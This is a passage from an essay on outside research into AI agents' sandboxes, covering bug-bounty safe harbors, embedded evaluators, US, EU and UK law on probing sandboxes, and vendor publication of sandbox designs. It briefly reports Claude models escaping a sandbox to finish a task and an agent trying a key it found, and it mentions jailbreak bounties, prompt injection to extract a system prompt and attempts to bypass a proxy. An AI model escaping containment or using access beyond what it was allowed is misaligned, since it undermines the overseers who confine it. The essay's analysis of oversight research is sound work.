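HackerOne (2026) launched its own safe harbor for AI research on 20 January and lists this paper among the recommendations behind it. Companies that adopt the safe harbor promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them.

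HackerOne's new safe harbor covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or getting around its safety measures, which traditional promises to security researchers may not cover. HackerOne also holds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Anthropic's rules lack or contradict these two principles.

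Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which products a company's programme covers. The safe harbor also contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open, so it is much closer to the legal safe harbor than to the technical one.

HackerOne's two standard promises to protect researchers may not cover an author who lists a sandbox's settings and finds nothing wrong. The older one, for security research, protects people who use a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The newer one is mainly about how AI systems behave.

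It is also unclear which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne applies the older promise to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the new one, after which they can display a badge. In its announcement, HackerOne names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but doesn't say that any of them has adopted the new terms. The blank field in Anthropic's record doesn't show whether Anthropic has. OpenAI launched its bounty on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, although it could make the same promises there.

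CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control over outside research. OpenAI, for example, selects members of a red teaming network through an application process and decides when to use them, which for some may mean only five to ten hours a year. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

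### Confidential bounties

Some invited programmes pay well but bar participants from publishing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all five of a set of questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI invited trusted specialists, vetted other applicants and required a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

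Publishing the prompts and answers could help somebody make a biological weapon, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Secrecy about whether anyone succeeded is harder to justify, because that fact alone gives an attacker little help and the public could learn something from it about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI can release the result, but participants can't correct its account if it leaves out something important.

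### Evaluators inside the companies

Pressure for more independent testing grew after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access".

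In private negotiations, however, both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work. A person familiar with earlier agreements told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments over redactions.

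Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-like access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun doing so with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave the six evaluators office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, and kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). But it can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

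This was a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's August risk report using only the internal version. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under the newer terms, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

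The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is. METR saw much more sensitive material the second time, which gave Anthropic more to remove. METR could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe, at least in general terms, the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence.

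OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Apollo Research is looking at whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour during a large training run, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models.

AI companies offer outside testers different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If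 OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing and facilities. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses internally, but it can publish results only about released models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results.

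Transluce will also be able to read models' original reasoning, the same kind of material that OpenAI warned o1's users not to look for.

| Who tests | What they can examine | What they can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Released products | Anything the law and the terms of service allow | The user's account |
| Participant in the GPT-5.5 biology bounty | One released model in one application | Nothing covered by the NDA | Who takes part, and all disclosure |
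| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information | Conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Two reports that explain their limits | Redaction requests and approved contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and internal tests | Findings on released models | Redaction requests and approval of Transluce's staff |

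Critics told NPR that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

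OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But the critics are right about the promise, since Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The evaluators also vary in their independence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down.

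### What evaluators and ordinary users can each find out

Evaluators inside a company can study a model before anyone else can use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but users can't inspect a training run or the alerts on a company's internal systems.

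Invited evaluators can look only where the company lets them. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to examine a customer's sandbox for undisclosed addresses like those Pluto found. A company can also decide not to invite anyone. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

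Ordinary users choose what to test, can test a product again whenever it changes, and don't have to show the company a draft. AprilNEA could publish the discovery of Antspace within hours, but an evaluator who found an unannounced product would almost certainly have to leave it out of the report.

Users' findings are also easier to check than METR's work at Anthropic, which hardly anyone can repeat. Another customer can open a session and repeat most of what a sandbox write-up describes, at least until the vendor changes the design. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in comments reported by EconoTimes that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

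An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could settle questions that users can't, such as whether the company really replaced gVisor with Firecracker in Claude Code on the web, though Anthropic might then redact the answer as confidential.

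## Is it legal to probe a sandbox and publish what is found?

In the United States, a user who looks around a sandbox that a vendor has opened for them is unlikely to be committing a computer crime, and can usually publish an accurate description of it. The main legal risk is breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict reverse engineering in their terms. The results are similar under European Union and United Kingdom law, but less certain on some points.

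No court appears to have ruled on an agent sandbox, so any answer must rely on cases about police databases, travel cards and car keys. This is not legal advice, and anyone facing a dispute needs a lawyer in their own country.

### Does reading the files count as unauthorised access?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who access a computer without authorisation and to people who exceed the authorisation they have. A customer is allowed to open a session, so any dispute would probably be about whether they exceeded their authorisation during it.

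The Supreme Court interpreted "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login for a law enforcement database and used it to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to get that information from that computer, whatever his reason for wanting it.

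The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the test with an example of two folders. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but might violate it by opening Folder X, which is closed to them.

Most of what users have published about sandboxes came from files they were entitled to access, because the vendor gave them a session and the system's permissions let them read the files. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether they were curious, wanted material for a blog post or worked for a competitor. They aren't entitled to access another customer's files or an internal server that requires a password. If the vendor has left that password in the sandbox, reading it may be lawful, but using it to log in to the server probably isn't.

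A rule that exists only in a model's instructions, like the folder limits that GPT-4 recited in 2023, is harder to classify. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit a user's access or contracts and policies can too. The digital rights group EFF argues that a hacking crime requires getting through a technical defence, and finds the footnote odd because most of the opinion supports that view. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* disagrees, arguing that the law should give cease-and-desist letters the same force it gives passwords.

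A rule in a model's output seems more like a policy than a password. Such a rule is an especially weak barrier in ChatGPT's sandbox because OpenAI's README contradicts it.

### When would prosecutors bring a case?

Federal prosecutors follow a narrower rule than the footnote might allow. Under the Department of Justice's manual chapter *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, they can charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knew that the area they entered was closed to them. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough for this charge, but entering somebody else's account on a shared service can be.

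Under the policy, even an ineffective barrier can matter, because it can show that the person knew they weren't supposed to pass it. Pluto Security's attempts to get around Anthropic's proxy therefore carried more legal risk than listing files, although all of them failed. The department also treats any access as unauthorised after a company clearly withdraws permission in a letter that the user receives and understands. A vendor that dislikes a write-up could use such a letter to make the author's later sessions legally dangerous, but not earlier ones.

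In May 2022 the Department of Justice also told prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Someone who describes a sandbox out of curiosity fits neither this definition nor Anthropic's bounty rules well, but they need the exception only if their access was unauthorised.

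The policy gives researchers no rights they could enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. It also has no effect on civil lawsuits under the same Act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. However, a company that sues usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The *Van Buren* opinion describes the relevant losses as technological harms, such as corrupted files, so the cost of a spoiled product launch probably wouldn't count.

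The Act also requires intent, which can be unclear when an agent does the exploring. If a user asks which operating system is running, and the agent decides by itself to try a key it has found, the user may not have intended that access. The user would find this much harder to argue after watching the agent try the key and telling it to continue.

### Is it circumvention?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council and others asked for an exemption covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems.

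The Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the researchers didn't need it. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), it went through the barriers the researchers had described:

- *Accounts.* A login system does control access. But someone who enters valid credentials has not circumvented it, even if they are breaking the terms of service or opened the account after a ban. Most of the district courts that have considered valid credentials agree.
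- *Rate limits.* These don't ask the user for a password or anything else before letting them in. They only require the user to slow down, and a researcher who waits is complying.
- *Safeguards in the model.* An almost endless variety of prompts will get through these, so they don't control access in the sense the law requires. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same process as any other prompt.

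The Office concluded that the researchers' real problem was that companies control the services they host and can suspend anyone. It noted that Reid Southen, the artist banned by Midjourney, had opened two more accounts and finished his project. It found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. It also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

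The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Some supporters of the request were fairly pleased. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" because the Office had said that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. A court could still disagree, and the Office described parts of the evidence as thin.

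Listing files in a hosted sandbox is an easier case than most the Office considered, because the user logs in normally and runs commands the product is designed to run. Section 1201 becomes relevant if the user decrypts a protected program or bypasses a login system.

An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers lawfully acquired devices, which helps people who study a sandbox on their own computer. Under the exemption, testing someone else's system requires the operator's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced in October that the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical device repair, which it will reconsider. The Office is accepting comments on ten classes of new or disputed exemptions until March 2027.

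### Copyright and the Claude Code takedowns

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not facts about how it works. A post reporting that a sandbox runs on Firecracker and has 8 GB of memory copies nothing that copyright protects. Quoting a few lines of settings to explain them is probably fair use. US courts have also allowed people to copy a whole program to study it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company did this because it had no other way to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console.

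Publishing the vendor's code itself is much riskier. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that a developer had undone the obfuscation that made Claude Code's source hard to read and posted the result on GitHub. Anthropic used a copyright takedown notice to have it removed.

A year later, Anthropic used the same procedure on a far larger scale after accidentally releasing Claude Code's source. Axios explains that the release pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic sent takedown notices to GitHub, which disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

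An affected developer known as Theo had no leaked code in his repository, only an edit he had proposed to one of Claude Code's instruction files. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes a reply that the removal "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz argued that a takedown notice against something that infringes no copyright is illegal. That claim is too strong for a notice sent by mistake, because US law penalises only people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement.

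A company can send one of these notices without going to court, and the hosting site usually removes the material quickly to avoid liability. If the author objects, the site generally has to restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the company sues. A wrong notice can keep a lawful write-up offline for a couple of weeks, which may be when most people would have read it.

It is also unclear how much of an AI company's code is covered by copyright. A US appeals court held in 2025 that, to be copyrighted, a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Code that Claude wrote with little human input may not qualify, but people may have contributed enough to the design and editing for copyright to cover parts of the program.

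Both uncertainties apply to a project called Claw-Code. Its developers used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python, and say the result contains none of Anthropic's files. heise's *Claude Code Leak* notes that Anthropic would have to decide whether an AI translation of its own AI-generated code infringes copyright. Translating protected code into another programming language can infringe, but reimplementing its ideas doesn't.

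### Trade secrets

Information counts as a trade secret under US federal law only if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Facts that any customer can learn by running a standard command are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Even for a real secret, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not count reverse engineering as an "improper means" of learning it. A company that sells a product generally takes the risk that a buyer will figure out how it works.

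However, someone who uses or publishes a secret they know was leaked by accident can be liable. Anyone who downloaded Claude Code's leaked source in March 2026 after reading about Anthropic's error is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who learned the same facts by studying the product. Employees and invited evaluators also have a duty of confidentiality that ordinary customers usually don't have.

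### What the terms of service forbid

A contract can restrict conduct that trade secret law allows. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms bar users from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. Anthropic's consumer terms bar users from decompiling, reverse engineering, or otherwise reducing its services "to human-readable form." Both make an exception where the law doesn't allow the restriction. Anthropic's terms also forbid using its services to develop competing products.

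Read literally, OpenAI's clause could cover even the name of the operating system, since that is an underlying component. But OpenAI invites users to explore, so it would have trouble persuading a court that listing the files is a breach. Anthropic's clause seems to be mostly about recovering code. Listing running processes doesn't do that, but extracting information from a compiled program comes much closer. Anthropic also hasn't given users a general invitation like OpenAI's.

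The most likely penalty for a breach is losing the account. The company can suspend it immediately without going to court. It could also sue for damages or seek a court order against further breaches.

Damages can be large when a competitor breaches a licence. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), Baystate had studied a rival's program and then released a competing one. A jury awarded about $3.8 million for breach of a software licence that banned reverse engineering, and a US appeals court upheld the licence. A company could probably prove much less loss from a blogger who sells nothing.

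Courts disagree about whether breaking such a clause also makes reverse engineering an improper way to learn a trade secret. In a related 2025 lawsuit, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused its competitor Pathway of using prompt injection to extract the system prompt of OpenEvidence's chatbot. That case concerned a model's instructions, so even a clear ruling would leave questions about sandboxes open.

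### The European Union

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish unauthorised access gained by infringing a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service alone shouldn't be grounds for prosecution. This is close to the US position after *Van Buren*, but some countries' criminal laws go further than the directive requires.

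A few countries explicitly protect researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws without permission, if they promptly report any they find and do no more than necessary. They may not publish without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement. The protection doesn't clearly extend to someone who only describes a system.

EU copyright law gives users stronger rights than US law to study a program by running it. Under the Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take this right away. Decompiling is more restricted, and is mostly allowed only to make other software work with the program or to correct errors.

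This clearly helps a user who studies a local sandbox. It is less certain to help with a hosted one, because the program runs on the vendor's server and the customer may not have a right to use a "copy". The exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms may therefore give European users more freedom with Claude Cowork than with Claude Code on the web.

Under the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, observing, studying and testing a product is also a lawful way to learn a secret. But a valid contract can limit this if the product isn't available to the public and the user only has lawful possession of it. ChatGPT looks like a public product because anyone can sign up for it, but a court might treat the server behind it differently. The directive also protects freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

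### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the least reassuring of these laws. It makes it a crime to use a computer to access any program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the person broke through a security measure, so whether the vendor consented may depend more on its terms and other statements. OpenAI's README would be useful evidence of consent.

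The Act as Parliament passed it has no defence for security research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government wanted to create one.

UK law on studying software and on trade secrets still largely follows the EU directives. A European or British user of an American company's sandbox may also have to consider US law, because the CFAA can apply to someone abroad who uses a computer in the United States.

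### Two judges, two security designs

Courts in the Netherlands and England ruled differently on whether researchers could publish the secret ciphers of widely used chips. Both cases involved Radboud University in Nijmegen and the computer scientist Flavio Garcia.

The Dutch case concerned the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by NXP and used in travel cards and building passes. Researchers at Radboud worked out its cipher and found serious weaknesses. They warned the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them.

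In July, the court refused to block publication. It rejected NXP's argument that copyright in the algorithm prevented it, and gave great weight to the freedom to publish scientific results. It also reasoned that the harm to NXP would come from making and selling a defective chip, not from an article describing the defects.

The English case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. Garcia, who had moved to the University of Birmingham, and two colleagues at Radboud planned to present a paper on its weaknesses in August 2013. They had told the chip's manufacturer of the weaknesses roughly nine months earlier, but Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May. It asked the High Court in London to keep the algorithm out of the paper.

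The researchers had found the algorithm by analysing Tango Programmer, a program sold online by another company, rather than by extracting it from the chip. Mr Justice Birss accepted that cutting open the chip to study it would have been legitimate. But he thought Volkswagen had a good chance of showing that the program's makers had obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. He granted a temporary injunction, citing the security of millions of cars.

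| | NXP v Radboud, 2008 | Volkswagen v Garcia, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Travel and access cards | Car immobilisers |
| Where the researchers got the cipher | From studying the product | From another company's program of doubtful origin |
| Warning before planned publication | About seven months to NXP | About nine months to the chip maker, three to Volkswagen |
| Could they publish part of the work? | The court allowed all of it | Yes, but they refused to remove the algorithm |
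| Result | Publication went ahead | Publication delayed by two years |

The source of the information probably mattered most. The English judge also had an obvious compromise, since the researchers could have explained the weaknesses without printing the full algorithm. The researchers published in 2015 with one sentence removed. Both decisions were made without a full trial and concerned chips that owners could not easily repair, so they are imperfect guides to a hosted sandbox that the vendor can fix in a day.

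A user who learns about a sandbox by running commands in their own session is in much the same position as the MIFARE researchers. Someone who relies on Claude Code's leaked source to write about a sandbox is closer to the position of the researchers in the Volkswagen case, even if everything they publish is true.

American courts are generally more reluctant to stop publication in advance. In August 2008 a federal judge temporarily barred three MIT students from giving a talk about flaws in Boston's transit cards, some of which used the MIFARE Classic. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after finding that the CFAA was unlikely to cover giving a talk.

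### Applying the law to AprilNEA's write-up

AprilNEA's post on Claude Code on the web is a useful test case because it involved reverse engineering, revealed an unannounced product and came from a potential competitor. The table shows how US law applies to what the post describes.

| Legal question | Likely position | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Low risk, since AprilNEA used standard tools in an ordinary session | Logging in to Antspace or another internal system |
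| Circumvention | Low risk, with no sign that AprilNEA broke any encryption | Decrypting a protected program |
| Copyright | Low risk for descriptions and short extracts | Posting Anthropic's programs |
| Trade secrets | Fairly low risk, since the information came from reverse engineering | Using leaked files or help from an employee |
| Contract | The main risk | Using the findings to build a competing product |

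Anthropic's best argument would be that AprilNEA breached its terms by reverse engineering its software. AprilNEA could reply that Anthropic had put the programs in a sandbox where customers can run whatever they like, and had left in labels that made the programs easy to read. That is a good reply to a claim that Antspace was a well-kept secret, but a weaker one to a breach of contract claim, because reverse engineering can breach the terms even when it is easy.

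Anthropic would then have to prove its losses from the breach. Early publicity isn't always harmful, and it would be hard to prove that a customer chose a rival because of the post. The claim would look more like *Bowers* if AprilNEA's team had copied Anthropic's method of starting sessions quickly, but nothing public suggests that the team did.

*Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* would be easier to defend, because running ordinary commands is hard to describe as decompiling. Its author's riskiest step was setting up a remote connection.

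## Should vendors publish the design themselves?

Vendors should usually publish the main design of their sandboxes. Customers would then know what they were trusting without reverse-engineering the sandbox. Vendors could still leave out unfixed flaws and unannounced products.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish a lot about their local sandboxes but less about their hosted ones. Customers can't verify most of what they are told about a hosted sandbox. Apple has shown that a vendor can let outsiders check what its servers are running, though this took an unusual amount of work. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union don't require vendors to describe a product's sandbox.

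### Anthropic's account of three products

In May 2026 Anthropic published an engineering article on how it contains Claude in three products:

- *claude.ai* runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files only for that session.
- *Claude Code* runs commands in an operating-system sandbox on the user's machine. By default they can read files, but they can write only in the user's working folder and can't reach the network.
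- *Claude Cowork* runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to the folder the user has chosen.

The article also gives reasons for the design, which users can rarely discover by inspecting a sandbox. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't respond, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. Some add-on tools now run outside the virtual machine too, so customers can't assume that it restricts them.

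Anthropic is fairly open about its failures. It describes the flaws that let a project run code before the user agreed to trust it, the phishing exercise, the leak of files from Cowork, and the gap in companies' security monitoring. It also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that Claude Code's automatic approval system misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

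The article leaves out the hosted sandboxes behind Claude Code on the web and Claude Managed Agents, both of which outsiders had already examined in detail, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic switched from gVisor to Firecracker. It also gives no software versions and omits Rehberger's earlier report of the Cowork flaw. A vendor chooses what to include when it writes about itself, so outside accounts are still useful after it has published its own.

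In its article, Anthropic thanks people who reported vulnerabilities but doesn't mention the users who had already described its designs. There is no evidence that those users' write-ups prompted the article. Anthropic also calls for the industry to invest in "disclosure norms" for agents but doesn't propose any.

### What documentation tells customers

Willison complains about poor documentation, and ChatGPT's sandbox is an example. In 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules described the sandbox better than the manual did, and an ordinary customer would have had no reason to read those rules.

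OpenAI documents the local version of Codex much more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains what each mode allows and says that the limits also apply to any program the agent starts, such as a package manager.

OpenAI has even explained a design that didn't work well enough. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, describes a first Windows prototype that blocked network access by changing settings that most programs follow but a malicious program could ignore. In the current design, the agent's commands run under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account from the network, but users need administrator permission to set it up.

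Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes five ways to confine the company's command-line agent. Customers can compare the agent with OpenAI's Codex by reading both companies' documentation. OpenAI turns off network access for Codex by default, whereas Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile on a Mac allows it. Both agents can read files well beyond the project folder, so the network setting strongly affects whether an agent could leak them.

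The companies also made different choices on Windows, which can label files and programs by trust level. A program with a low label can't change files with a higher one. OpenAI considered giving the project folder a low label, so that a sandboxed agent could write there and nowhere else. It rejected the idea because any other program with a low label on the computer could then change the folder too. Google uses this kind of label, and warns that files keep the label after the session ends. Outsiders can debate which approach is better because both companies explained their choices.

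### Published code

Source code gives outsiders a more reliable way to check a design than documentation, which can be wrong or out of date. The code for both Codex and Gemini CLI is public. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) traces Codex's rules through the code to the operating-system features that enforce them. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* is a similar analysis of Google's tool.

Claude Code is not open source, but Anthropic released its local sandbox component as open source so that "the boundary is auditable". The package had about 340,000 downloads in one month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*. At least one outside project, Grida, uses the component as its model for confining agents, and its *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* refers to an audited release.

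However, an audit of the sandbox component doesn't cover the rest of Claude Code. The flaws that let a project run code too early came from how Claude Code read the project's settings, so someone who checked only the sandbox component would probably have missed them.

Vendors can also stop publishing their code. Prasakis notes that Daytona moved into private repositories in June 2026. Only a month earlier, Andronchik and Lokhmakov had found it up to date in their comparison of five products. Outsiders would now find it harder to repeat that check.

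### Describing a design and proving it

Users can test whether a local sandbox's documentation is right, but with a hosted sandbox they can check only what is visible from inside.

Publishing the source code wouldn't solve this problem. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that users have no widely available way to confirm that a server is running the published version. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, to provide one. It works as follows:

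1. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of each software release in a public log. If Apple removed an entry, outsiders could detect it.
2. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days, so that researchers can inspect it and compare it with the fingerprint.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a signed statement from the server's security hardware about which software the server is running.
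4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it.

If Apple secretly changed the software on a server, users' devices should refuse to send that server anything. Willison (2024), in *Private Cloud Compute*, found this the most impressive part of the design. An ordinary privacy promise may stop being true after an update, but here the devices check the server's software for every request.

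### What Apple lets researchers do

Apple first gave auditors and selected researchers early access to material on Private Cloud Compute. In October 2024 it opened the material to everyone, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. It released a detailed security guide, the source code for some important components, and tools for running the server software on a Mac. Researchers can modify the software and send it test requests, so they can check Apple's claims by experiment as well as by reading.

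Apple also extended its bug bounty to the service.

| Finding | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that obtains a user's request data | $250,000 |
| Obtaining that data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the server's signed statement doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure of data through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

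Apple is open about the design but expects researchers to keep unfixed flaws secret. Under its bounty rules, researchers lose their reward if they publish a flaw before it is fixed.

In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised the design but warned that users would still have to trust Apple, because Apple controls the keys that servers use to prove what they are running and decides how much code to release. Trail of Bits wrote this before Apple had released any of the code, so the concern about releasing code is now weaker.

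Apple has since addressed part of the first concern too. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware. There, the proof for components that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent vendors, though Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. The expansion suggests that other companies could build something similar without designing their own chips.

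An agent's sandbox would be harder to verify than PCC. PCC servers run only code that Apple has signed, and Apple deliberately left out a command line. An agent's sandbox exists to run new code, so nobody can list all of it in advance. But a vendor could prove which isolation software surrounds that code and which addresses the egress control permits. With such proof, customers of Claude Managed Agents could have known about the six extra addresses without waiting for Pluto Security to find them.

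Some customers can avoid the problem by using the self-hosted option described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. That option suits companies with their own security staff better than individuals.

### Objections to publishing

Cost is a serious objection to copying PCC. Trail of Bits judged the effort behind it extremely high, and a small company selling sandboxes could hardly afford it. Writing a description of the design takes far less work, and vendors of local agents already do this because customers need the description to choose their settings.

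Vendors might also object that their designs change too often. OpenAI, for example, now tells Linux users to install a different tool for Codex's sandbox than Willison described in November 2025. But users' descriptions go out of date just as quickly, and the vendor is best placed to keep a description current because it knows when it has changed the design.

The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason not to publish what they can already see from inside the sandbox, and the vendor can still withhold its alert rules and unfixed flaws. Apple accepted more exposure than this when it promised to publish the startup code for its Private Cloud Compute servers in readable form, which it had never done for any other platform.

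Commercial secrets are mostly a reason for the vendor to write the description itself. A vendor with valuable code can do what Apple did and release it under a licence that permits only limited use. Anthropic could also have described Claude Code on the web without mentioning Antspace, which AprilNEA had no reason to leave out.

These replies support publishing the main components, the boundaries between them, the default permissions and the full list of addresses a sandbox can reach, but not details such as the names of internal servers.

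### Do frontier AI laws require it?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish a framework explaining how they approach ten subjects, most of which concern catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

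Two of the ten subjects are fairly close to sandboxes. One is how the developer protects unreleased model weights, and the other is how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer might mention its internal sandboxes there, but the law doesn't require it to describe the sandbox in a product. The separate report for each new model covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

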